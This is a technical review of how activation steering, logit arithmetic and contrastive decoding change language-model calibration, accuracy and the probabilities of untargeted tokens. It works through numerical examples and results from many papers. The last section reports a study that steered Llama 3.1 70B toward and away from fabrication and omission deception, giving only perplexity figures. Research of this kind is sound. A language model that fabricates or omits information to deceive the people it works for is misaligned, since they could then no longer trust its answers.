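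In the reported experiments, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than ordinary vector addition at the same steering success. Most of that advantage probably comes from preserving the activation's length, since Slerp also preserves it and performed almost as well. The accuracies below are averages over six short benchmarks and a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Slerp | COAST |
|---|---|---|
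| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88% | 72.17% |

On Qwen2.5 14B, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. However, the data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering both increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of the change might show a similar correlation. Σ also describes the directions in which activations usually vary, which need not be the directions to which the logits are most sensitive, so low collateral damage does not guarantee a small change in the probabilities.

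Another way to limit steering's side effects is to steer fewer tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose at random whether to steer each position, using a fixed probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Emotion steering needed a larger share of tokens, with 70% giving over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

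Steering fewer tokens lowers the average error but not the error on the steered tokens. Suppose a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and steering raises this to 0.86. If steering applies to a random half of such answers, average confidence is 0.78 and the average error is 8 percentage points, but the steered answers are still off by 16. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, which would make the error on those tokens larger. Steering can also affect the unsteered positions, since later layers can still use steered activations from earlier in the text.

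Sparse logit arithmetic avoids that last problem. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) proposes a gate that adjusts the probabilities only at a few pivotal tokens, using the estimated reward of the text that would follow. At all other tokens, the probabilities are the same as the unadjusted model would give after the same text. But the pivotal tokens may be the ones whose calibration matters most, such as the first word of a yes/no answer.

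### Training towards a chosen distribution

The methods above treat the original distribution as the ideal. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, instead specify what the changed distribution should be. They fine-tuned a model separately for each of three styles, which were elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. If p₀ is the original model's distribution and pₖ is the distribution after fine-tuning for style k, the target for a mixture with strengths sₖ is

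Q(x) ∝ p₀(x) × Πₖ (pₖ(x) / p₀(x))^sₖ

This is logit arithmetic used as a training target. Setting one strength to 1 and the rest to 0 gives exactly the model fine-tuned for that style. Setting all three to 1 multiplies the three ratios, which is a Bayesian update only if the styles are independent given the next token.

The fine-tuning produced small sets of weight changes that can be added together. Kunda and colleagues added correction terms for each combination of styles and trained these to minimise the KL divergence from Q to the merged model's distribution. To get an ordinary steering vector for each style, they then calculated how a layer's activation responds to a small increase in each sₖ and averaged this over many prompts. A further training step made the response more linear, to make the vectors more accurate.

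At a single layer, these vectors produced the requested styles 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Most of the gap comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the vectors scored 64.7% and the best existing method for that model scored 25.4%. The corresponding scores were 42.5% and 39.2% on Mistral 7B, and 32.0% and 31.3% on Gemma 4 E2B.

The probabilities after steering may still be far from Q. Training matched the merged weights to Q, but the vectors only approximate those weights. The merged weights produced the requested styles 79.9% of the time when applied directly at every layer, so the single-layer vectors lose much of the effect. The tests scored style and did not measure the distance from Q or the calibration of the result.

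### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Fidelity helps calibration only if the original model was well calibrated, which is often not the case. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses four open models (versions of Llama 3.1, Vicuna, OLMo 2 and Mistral) because they had gone through preference training and were notably poorly calibrated. A strict cap would preserve their errors. At 0.001 nats, confidence can fall by at most 2.2 percentage points, which is too little to correct a model that is overconfident by 20 points.

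A looser cap on KL divergence permits more correction but more damage. Moving a yes/no answer from 0.70 to 0.87 produces a divergence of about 0.10 nats, within the range that *SteerCheck* uses. If 0.70 was right, the steered model is overconfident by 17 percentage points.

An average also doesn't show which tokens changed. If a 16-token answer has an average divergence of 0.1 nats per token, the whole 1.6 nats could fall on the one token that decides the answer, enough to lower the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.04. This is a realistic worry, because *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that the divergence caused by steering is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. An average over neutral prompts has a similar weakness, and *SteerCheck* acknowledges that its budget holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens.

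A cap checked at every token would prevent large shifts at decisive positions. It would also need extra computation throughout generation and might block the intervention where it was supposed to work.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Recalibration fits a correction to the modified distribution. The simplest version is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, T. To choose T, an evaluator collects questions with known answers and finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on them. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes a typical search, which tries 60 values between 0.05 and 5 and then refines the best one.

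Fitting a single parameter, T, can improve calibration considerably. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators, fitting T on a random half of the data and measuring ECE on the other half. The figures are averages over 20 such splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
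| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |

All four fitted temperatures are above 5, so a search that stopped there would have missed them.

Temperature scaling works best when an intervention has sharpened every distribution by the same factor, as contrastive decoding does with a uniform amateur. It cannot undo a change in token order, as in the joy example at α = 2, where "joyful" ranks first but is right only 5% of the time. In that example, the log loss keeps falling as T increases, so temperature scaling can do no better than give each of the four words a probability of 0.25. This is worse than the original model, which gave "table" its correct probability of 0.50.

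A separate offset for each token would undo the tilt exactly. Vector scaling fits such offsets, along with a multiplier for each token. For yes/no answers, Platt scaling does the same by fitting a slope and an intercept to the log-odds. If steering added 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, an intercept of −1 would remove the error, which no choice of temperature could do.

More flexible corrections need more data and can overfit. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, and ranked them by improvement in Brier score. A correction that uses only the model's output cannot improve how well its predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, so any improvement in the score must come from calibration.

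Structured matrix scaling did best overall when there were more than two options. It makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset, and penalises large weights to prevent overfitting. On one set of image experiments it beat about 95% of its rivals, while the uncorrected model beat less than 20%. Matrix scaling without suitable penalties was barely better than using a single temperature. Methods that sort predictions into bins tended to improve ECE but often worsened the Brier score, so a correction chosen by ECE alone could be harmful.

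Berta and colleagues did not test language models, and matrix scaling would be hard to use on a full vocabulary. It has K(K + 1) numbers to fit for K options, which is 20 for the four letters of a multiple-choice test but about 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. On classical yes/no prediction tasks, no method consistently beat the uncorrected model.

Some direct evidence on steered language models comes from *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), which applies temperature scaling, Platt scaling and two other corrections after steering meant to improve a model's confidence estimates. The tests used Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, TruthfulQA and AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Recalibration could improve calibration further, but the gains from the two methods were not consistently additive. This shows that steering and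 recalibration can work together, though steering designed to improve confidence estimates is an easier case than steering for style or persona.

Errors that vary with the context are harder to repair. In the earlier example of unequal shifts, a correction based only on the steered probability can lower it from 0.70 to 0.66, but it cannot distinguish answers that deserve more confidence from those that deserve less. That would require other information, such as the unsteered model's probabilities.

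Temperature scaling also cannot restore discarded tokens. Contrastive decoding usually has a plausibility cutoff, which removes every token whose expert probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Suppose the expert correctly gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cutoff is 0.2 times the top probability, or 0.12. Even before any contrast is applied, removing the third token raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. A temperature of 1.7 would return the first to 0.60 but raise the second to 0.40. The third stays at zero at any temperature, although it is right 10% of the time. The log loss is infinite in those cases, so the usual way of fitting the temperature fails unless the evaluator leaves them out.

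## Whether calibration error rises: measurements on multiple-choice questions and generated answers

In theory, an intervention could raise, lower or not change calibration error, depending on the model and the intervention's strength. The most direct test is to ask a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without the intervention and compare its calibration error. Researchers have rarely published this comparison for interventions that aren't meant to improve calibration, such as those that change style. They have more often measured accuracy, or how well a model's uncertainty separates good outputs from bad ones.

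### The multiple-choice test

The evaluator shows the model a question with options labelled A to D and reads the next-token probabilities where the answer letter should come. The evaluator then divides the four letters' probabilities by their total so that they add up to one. The most likely letter counts as the answer, and its rescaled probability as the confidence. The evaluator computes the ECE, then repeats the process with the intervention on. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* reads confidence from the letters in this way, which gave better calibration in preliminary experiments than asking the model to state its confidence in words.

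Rescaling the answer letters' probabilities to sum to 1 can hide a large change in the model's output. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A steering vector that makes the model chatty cuts each of these to a fifth, so 81% of the probability now goes to other openings, such as "Great question". After rescaling, A has a confidence of 0.63 both before and after steering. If the same happens on every question, the ECE stays the same even though the model now rarely answers with a letter.

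*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar shift in Gemma 3 27B, which could abstain instead of answering. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. This shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers would be hidden if an evaluator rescaled the probabilities over the real answers alone. Reporting the total probability on the real answers alongside the ECE would reveal it.

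How an evaluator measures confidence can also change the conclusion about whether calibration gets worse. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) at first found that post-training did not always harm calibration, but under stricter conditions they found that it consistently did. A before-and-after test therefore needs to keep the prompt, answer options and method of measuring confidence the same.

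Noise from small samples raises ECE, because ECE adds up absolute gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of about 0.7 on every question and its answers are split into ten bins of equal size, its ECE would still average about 8 percentage points with 200 questions and about 2.6 points with 2,000, purely by chance. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) estimates this effect by simulating 10,000 sets of outcomes as though the predictions were perfectly calibrated and computing the ECE of each set.

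Steering or logit arithmetic may also change accuracy, which can raise the ECE even if average confidence stays the same. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so if average confidence stays at 70% while accuracy falls from 66% to 56%, the minimum ECE rises from 4 points to 14. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy and average confidence alongside the ECE, and preferably the Brier score.

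### Controls

A change in ECE could come from the concept in the steering vector or from disturbing the activations at all. Random vectors of the same length help distinguish the two. If a joy vector and a set of random vectors all raise ECE by about five points, the increase has little to do with joy. The ambiguity experiments set steering strength as a percentage of the average activation length at the chosen layer, which makes it easier to compare vectors across layers and models. Vectors of the same length can still have different effects, so a stricter test would also include random vectors that cause the same KL divergence as the steering vector.

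Another useful control is to set the original model's temperature so that its average entropy over the answer letters matches the changed model's, then compare the two models' calibration errors. This separates a change in how sharp the probabilities are from a change in how much information they carry about the correct answer.

For example, suppose a calibrated model gives each of its answers to a set of yes/no questions a probability of 0.70, and an intervention raises this to 0.85. Applying a temperature of 0.49 to the original model would raise the probability by the same amount but leave accuracy at 70%, making the model overconfident by 15 points. If the changed model is also right 70% of the time, the intervention is no better than the temperature change. If it is right 80% of the time, it is overconfident by only 5 points, and the intervention has probably added useful information.

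### Calibration after steering with another purpose

Researchers seldom check calibration as a side effect of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that they usually assess side effects after steering, on a few hand-picked metrics. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) includes ECE curves for steering, and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large ECE reduction, but both papers study confidence stated in words and steering meant to correct it.

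The ambiguity paper has the closest test of this question. Steering Llama 3.3 70B with a sentiment vector, or with 20 random directions, barely changed its calibration error, which counts against the idea that any change to the activations ruins calibration. But this result covers only one large model, and a vector that hardly affects the probabilities of the answer letters would also leave their calibration nearly unchanged. The ambiguity vectors, which the researchers hoped would improve calibration, did so only sporadically across models and datasets.

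*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) mainly introduces its own correction, but it also tests CorrSteer, which steers with features whose activity correlates with a desired result. On a set of MMLU questions, DeepSeek-7B-Chat's ECE was 22.12 points without CorrSteer and 22.01 with it, and accuracy stayed at about 51%. The paper also reports the most extensive comparison of calibration before and after a standard steering method.

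### CORAL

CORAL starts from the probability pⱼ that a model gives each answer option j. The residual is the difference between the ideal value and this probability:

rⱼ = yⱼ − pⱼ

Here yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Calibration only requires the residuals to average zero among options the model gives the same probability. Miao and colleagues say that a perfectly calibrated model has residuals of zero, but that would require the model to be certain and correct on every question.

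CORAL runs the model on the question once with each option and averages the activations over the option's tokens at one layer. A small neural network predicts the residual from this average. CORAL subtracts the mean prediction across the options from each option's prediction, multiplies the result by a strength γ and adds it to the option's original probability. It then sets any negative values to zero and renormalises.

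Suppose the original probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the predicted residuals are −0.2, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.05. With γ = 1, the new probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so the model's answer changes from the first option to the second.

CORAL reads the activations without changing them, although Miao and colleagues call this steering. It recalibrates using the activations as well as the output probabilities, so it can make different adjustments to two answers that have the same confidence. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot do this for yes/no answers.

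They tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, using about 8,000 labelled questions to train each network. Averaged over the models and the main tests, accuracy rose by 10% and ECE fell by 50%, both in relative terms. On MMLU, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% and its ECE fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. An ECE of 3.3 points is close to the noise level, since even a perfectly calibrated model would average about 2.8 points with 2,800 questions, 25 bins and confidences spread evenly from 0.25 to 1.

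Networks trained on CommonsenseQA and RACE, which test common sense and reading comprehension, also improved results on four other benchmarks, raising accuracy by 14% and cutting ECE by 49% in relative terms. The gains were uneven. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 74.4%, but its ECE fell only from 4.8 points to 4.1.

Miao and colleagues compared CORAL with several other methods, but not with temperature scaling on the same labelled questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop in ECE required information from the activations. Temperature scaling could not have produced the gain in accuracy, because it never changes the top option.

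They also found that the information was spread widely through the network. In DeepSeek, it took 526 of the 960 attention heads to predict the residual with 80% of the available accuracy. They then used sparse autoencoders to split activations into many narrower features. Removing any one of 300 selected features changed the ECE by 0.0125 points on average, and steering with the 128 that seemed most helpful raised it by 0.14 points. This makes it less surprising that steering a small part of the network does little for calibration.

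### The figures for Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI, 2023), one of CORAL's competitors, is a steering method meant to make answers more truthful. It shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along directions that separate truthful answers from untruthful ones. The original ITI experiments used KL divergence to check fidelity. Miao and colleagues report the ECE before and after ITI, and their results on the four new benchmarks appear to show directly whether calibration error rises. All ECE values are in percentage points.

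| Benchmark | Model | Unsteered ECE | ITI ECE | ITI ÷ unsteered | CORAL ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral | 8.58 | 26.01 | 3.03 | 3.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 4.84 | 14.67 | 3.03 | 4.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek | 6.20 | 18.80 | 3.03 | 5.45 |
| HellaSwag | Mistral | 32.88 | 12.18 | 0.37 | 3.10 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen | 28.51 | 10.56 | 0.37 | 10.43 |
| HellaSwag | DeepSeek | 29.48 | 10.92 | 0.37 | 11.37 |
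| OpenBookQA | Mistral | 11.40 | 11.40 | 1.00 | 10.66 |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen | 17.64 | 17.64 | 1.00 | 7.21 |
| OpenBookQA | DeepSeek | 17.12 | 17.12 | 1.00 | 11.47 |
| Math-MC | Mistral | 20.16 | 75.94 | 3.77 | 3.20 |
| Math-MC | Qwen | 5.12 | 19.29 | 3.77 | 3.22 |
| Math-MC | DeepSeek | 13.11 | 49.39 | 3.77 | 6.46 |

Taken at face value, the results show that ITI triples calibration error on science questions, nearly quadruples it on mathematics, and cuts it by almost two-thirds on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Sharper probabilities could explain the HellaSwag improvement, because unsteered Mistral was underconfident on many of the questions. It answered 81% of them correctly, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 19 points, but its ECE was 33.

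The ratios of steered to unsteered scores are a serious problem, however. On each benchmark, ITI multiplies the ECE by the same number in all three models, to three significant figures. Accuracy also falls by the same proportion in every model on two benchmarks, to 61.4% of the unsteered value on Math-MC and 91.6% on HellaSwag. Separate experiments on three models would be very unlikely to agree this closely, and the paper's description of its ITI setup does not explain the pattern.

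At least one set of values is also impossible, because the Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE. For Mistral with ITI on Math-MC, the ECE is 0.759, so the Brier score must be at least 0.576, but the table gives 0.516.

CORAL's own results do not show the constant ratios. The ITI figures should not count as three separate measurements, and they are weak evidence on whether truthfulness steering raises or lowers ECE. The same caution applies to the slight improvement Miao and colleagues report for ITI on MMLU, where ECE falls to 96.1% of its former value for both Mistral and DeepSeek.

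### Accuracy losses under feature steering

The evidence that some steering methods reduce accuracy is much better. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features.

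Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of their responses from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | No request | Request in the prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
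| 70B accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one, compared with making no request. Requesting the same behaviour in the prompt caused no loss, so the drop came from changing the activations.

The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the style requested. With the 8B model, steering for concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering for humour reduced it to 32.2% and steering for an educational tone reduced it to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, as incoherent text often did. Some of the loss therefore came from responses that didn't give an answer in the right format. Rescaling probabilities over the answer letters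 would hide this kind of change.

They did not measure ECE, but the accuracy losses suggest that it rose. If the 8B model was calibrated before steering, its average confidence would have had to fall by 18 points to match its drop in accuracy, and nothing in the method makes confidence track accuracy.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), fixed vectors meant to correct medical answers instead lowered accuracy on 1,273 questions by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Vectors tailored to particular kinds of failure made almost no difference. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted which answers were correct better than standard measures of uncertainty did. CORAL uses such information to correct each option differently, which a fixed vector cannot do.

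Steering does not always cause a large loss of accuracy. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of steering towards or away from behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. They chose one strength for each method, then measured accuracy on four unrelated sets of questions. Contrastive activation addition, a difference-of-means method, often reduced accuracy very little on Llama models. Two methods based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, caused larger and more consistent losses. Accuracy might therefore change little with one vector and fall severely with another, and the effect on calibration could vary just as much.

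### Uncertainty in generated answers

Computing ECE requires answers that are either right or wrong, and a confidence that represents the chance of being right. Translations, however, vary in quality, and a translation's probability is the chance of producing that exact sequence of words, which may be one in many thousands even for a good translation. Evaluators therefore often check only whether the model is more certain about its better outputs.

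The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a model's uncertainty ranks its outputs by quality. An evaluator discards outputs, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of those that remain. PRR is the area under this curve divided by the area under the curve produced by discarding the worst outputs first. On a scale where 100 is ideal, a negative score means the model tended to be more certain about worse outputs.

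Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, used PRR to compare nine decoding methods on question answering, summarisation, translation and programming. They measured uncertainty by the negative log-probability of the whole output and, separately, by the average entropy of its next-token distributions. The baseline was greedy search, which always takes the most likely token.

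One of the methods, DoLa, is logit arithmetic within a single model. For tokens that pass a plausibility cutoff, the score is the log-probability at the final layer minus the log-probability at an earlier layer (*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, 2026).

On TriviaQA, DoLa reduced Zephyr 7B's average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.26. The average negative log-probability of its outputs fell from 15.8 to 12.6, so a typical output became about 24 times more probable, though shorter answers could explain part of this. PRR based on output probability, which measures how well that probability separates better answers from worse ones, fell only from 64.9 to 63.9.

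DoLa lowered entropy for all three models on every task except summarisation with Llama 2. Hashimoto and colleagues describe its scores as overconfident, which is plausible, but lower entropy cannot establish this without a matching comparison of accuracy. A related test in *The Alignment Paradox* gives little reason to expect accuracy to rise enough to match the added confidence. It applied 24 settings of layer contrast to 200 answers that a model had confidently got wrong and 200 that it had confidently got right. The best Mistral-7B setting it reports corrected 22 wrong answers but made 16 correct ones wrong.

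Contrastive decoding, using amateur models with about a billion parameters, had much larger effects. The table shows PRR based on output probability for some of the results, with output quality measured by RougeL, Comet, AlignScore or Pass@1.

| Task and quality measure | Llama 2, greedy | Llama 2, contrastive | Llama 3, greedy | Llama 3, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, RougeL | 63.0 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 17.8 |
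| Summaries, RougeL | 14.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | −9.2 |
| Translation, Comet | 46.5 | 54.2 | 82.3 | −57.1 |
| Translation, AlignScore | 19.0 | 50.4 | 20.5 | −34.5 |
| Programs, Pass@1 | −11.0 | −7.2 | −30.8 | −51.4 |
| Reported mean of all seven results | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.6 | −19.1 |

The seven individual results for Llama 2 actually average 24.6 with greedy search and 24.1 with contrastive decoding, but on either calculation the mean hardly changes, even though the results collapsed on factual questions and improved greatly on translation. On Llama 3, the order reversed for translation, so the outputs to which the model gave the highest probability tended to be the worst.

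Output length may be partly responsible, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole output. Average token entropy does not add up over tokens, and when it was used as the measure of uncertainty, Llama 3's mean PRR fell only from 22.4 to 15.4. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the pairing of expert and amateur models.

Contrastive decoding sometimes flattened the distribution. Llama 2's average entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.25 on TriviaQA and from 0.16 to 0.54 on summaries, which fits the earlier result that contrast can raise or lower entropy.

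SLED, another method that contrasts layers, had an average negative log-probability of −1,721 on TriviaQA. Real probabilities cannot produce a negative value, so the scores were probably not normalised, and their PRR is little evidence of how SLED affects probabilities.

### Ranking and level

PRR depends only on how the outputs rank by uncertainty, while ECE depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose a calibrated model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.80 and 40 answers a confidence of 0.45. An intervention raises these to 0.97 and 0.80 without changing any answers. The ranking and PRR stay the same, but the model is now badly overconfident.

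The Brier score can be split to show both effects:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups with different confidence, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, which is 66% throughout this example, so it stays at 0.224.

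| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.195 |
| 0.97 and 0.80 | 0.242 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.261 |
| 0.66 for all answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.224 |

The overconfident model has the same resolution as the original, but its Brier score is worse than that of a model that assigns every answer the same confidence.

Using PRR, Hashimoto and colleagues found no general tendency for RLHF to make Llama 3 overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning more than tripled average ECE. Both results can be true, because ECE measures the level of confidence, while PRR measures only how confidence ranks answers and so cannot detect overconfidence that doesn't change the ranking.

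If an intervention changes the level of confidence but preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, as DoLa nearly did with Zephyr on TriviaQA, a correction based on known answers may be enough to repair calibration. A reversed ranking is harder to fix. A flexible correction could assign higher confidence to Llama 3's less probable translations, but the same rule would do harm on TriviaQA, where the model's more probable answers were still better.

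## Whether the shift reaches tokens the intervention did not target

Steering towards joy should make joyful words more likely without changing whether "table" is more likely than "chair", or what the model predicts in an article about bridges. Because probabilities add up to one, making joyful words more likely necessarily lowers the total probability of the other tokens. If steering also changes the odds between those other tokens, it can harm the calibration of predictions that have nothing to do with joy.

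### Probability removed and odds reshaped

Suppose a model gives a target token a probability of 0.10 and three other tokens 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. Adding ln 9 (about 2.2) to the target's logit multiplies its weight by nine, so the weights become 0.90, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 1.8, gives the target 0.50 and the others 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The other three tokens each lose the same share of their probability, so their ratio is still 5 to 3 to 2.

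The entropy of the whole distribution splits into two parts:

H = h(t) + (1 − t) × H_rest

Here t is the target's probability, and h(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) is the uncertainty about whether the target comes next. H_rest is the entropy among the other tokens after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The boost leaves H_rest at 1.03 nats. Total entropy goes from 0.33 + 0.9 × 1.03 = 1.25 nats to 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.03 = 1.21 nats, so it hardly changes even though the target is five times as likely.

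KL divergence splits in the same way, into a part for the target's own change and a part for the rest:

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(target or not) + (1 − t) × KL_rest

Here t is the target's original probability. KL_rest, the off-target divergence that *FishBack* measures, is zero for this boost. The last column below shows an intervention that also reverses the odds among A, B and C.

| | Original | Target boosted | Boosted, odds reversed |
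|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| H_rest (nats) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| KL from original (nats) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Entropy cannot distinguish the two interventions because it ignores which token has which probability, but KL divergence can. After the pure boost, removing the target and rescaling the remaining probabilities recovers their original odds. After the reversal, the model gives C a higher probability than A, which is wrong if the original odds were right.

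### What would count as harmless

An intervention would be harmless to untargeted tokens if KL_rest were close to zero on prompts where the target behaviour belongs, so that the other tokens kept their odds, and if the whole KL divergence were close to zero on unrelated prompts.

A pure boost meets the second condition almost automatically. If it multiplies the weight of tokens with a combined probability t by a factor k, the divergence is

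ln(1 + t(k − 1)) − t ln k

With k = 9, the divergence is 0.37 nats when t is 0.10 but only 0.0006 nats when t is 0.0001, which might be the value for joyful words in the article about bridges. A large divergence on unrelated text is therefore a sign that an intervention does more than boost its target.

A strict reading of "close to zero" requires every position, not just the average, to stay within the 0.001-nat limit that Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram used. Both conditions concern fidelity, not calibration.

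### Why real interventions change the odds

Logit arithmetic could produce a pure boost by adding a constant to the target tokens' logits and nothing to the rest. DExperts and proxy-tuning instead add the difference between two small models at every token in the vocabulary. This multiplies the odds of one untargeted token i against another, j, by

[(P⁺(i) / P⁻(i)) / (P⁺(j) / P⁻(j))]ʷ

The odds stay the same only if the expert and the anti-expert assign the same odds. Suppose the toxic comments used for training discuss politics more than the non-toxic ones, so the anti-expert gives "election" twice the probability that the expert does, while both give "recipe" the same probability. With w = 2, the odds of "election" against "recipe" fall to a quarter of what they were, although neither word is toxic.

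Activation steering is more constrained than logit arithmetic. If the readout from activation to logits is linear, adding αv to the activation changes the log-odds between tokens i and j by α(wᵢ − wⱼ)·v, where wᵢ is the row of the readout matrix W for token i. To leave the odds between all untargeted tokens unchanged, v would have to be perpendicular to wᵢ − wⱼ for every pair of them. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 dimensions in its activations, so these differences almost certainly span the whole activation space. In that case, only v = 0 would leave the odds unchanged.

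Only a few tokens have much probability in any one context, so adding the steering vector v may still come close to a pure boost of the target tokens there. That match may not hold in other contexts, because the likely tokens change while v stays fixed. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, off-target tokens can gain probability at low steering strengths, which never happens under a pure boost, before losing it at higher strengths.

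The right standard also depends on the concept. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that come in pairs, such as male and female. After "He is my", an ideal intervention towards female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

When two concepts are paired, an intervention can raise one without taking probability from every other token. Suppose "father" has a probability of 0.40, "mother" 0.10 and "friend" 0.50. The ideal way to raise "mother" to 0.40 is to lower "father" to 0.10, which leaves "friend" at 0.50. Boosting only "mother" to 0.40 lowers "father" to 0.27 and "friend" to 0.33, so "friend" needlessly loses a third of its probability.

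To measure this, Park and colleagues merge each pair of tokens into one outcome, so "father" and "mother" become "parent", and compare the distributions before and after steering. The divergence is zero for the ideal change and 0.06 nats for the pure boost. They also track the total probability of the paired tokens and how much the ranking of the merged outcomes changes.

Researchers steered Gemma 3 4B at the activation that feeds the softmax, using web text and concepts such as English to French. Simply adding a vector often moved probability to unrelated tokens. In a sentence ending "to build and", steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" temporarily gave substantial probability to "to". A method they designed to minimise the divergence moved less probability to unrelated tokens.

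Plain addition sometimes worked well, especially when the vector was the difference between average activations. The paired tokens then kept about the same total probability and the off-target divergence stayed low, though the ranking of off-target outcomes could still change considerably. Park and colleagues note that unchanged logit differences do not guarantee unchanged probabilities, because softmax also depends on all the other logits. Their experiments cover only the last step of the model, whereas most people steer at intermediate layers.

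### Perplexity on unrelated text

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) has the clearest figures for intermediate layers. Luikham steered Llama 3.1 70B towards and away from two forms of deception, fabrication and omission, by adding vectors at 14 of the model's 80 layers. Some vectors came from activations at the last token of the prompt, and others from activations over the response. Luikham then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where the unsteered model scored 4.81. The ranges below cover both forms of deception and both directions of steering.

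| Source of vector | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 5.2–5.8 | 7.3–9.1 | 13.4–17.9 |
| Response tokens | 5.5–8.0 | 9.4–64.5 | 35.5–11,146 |
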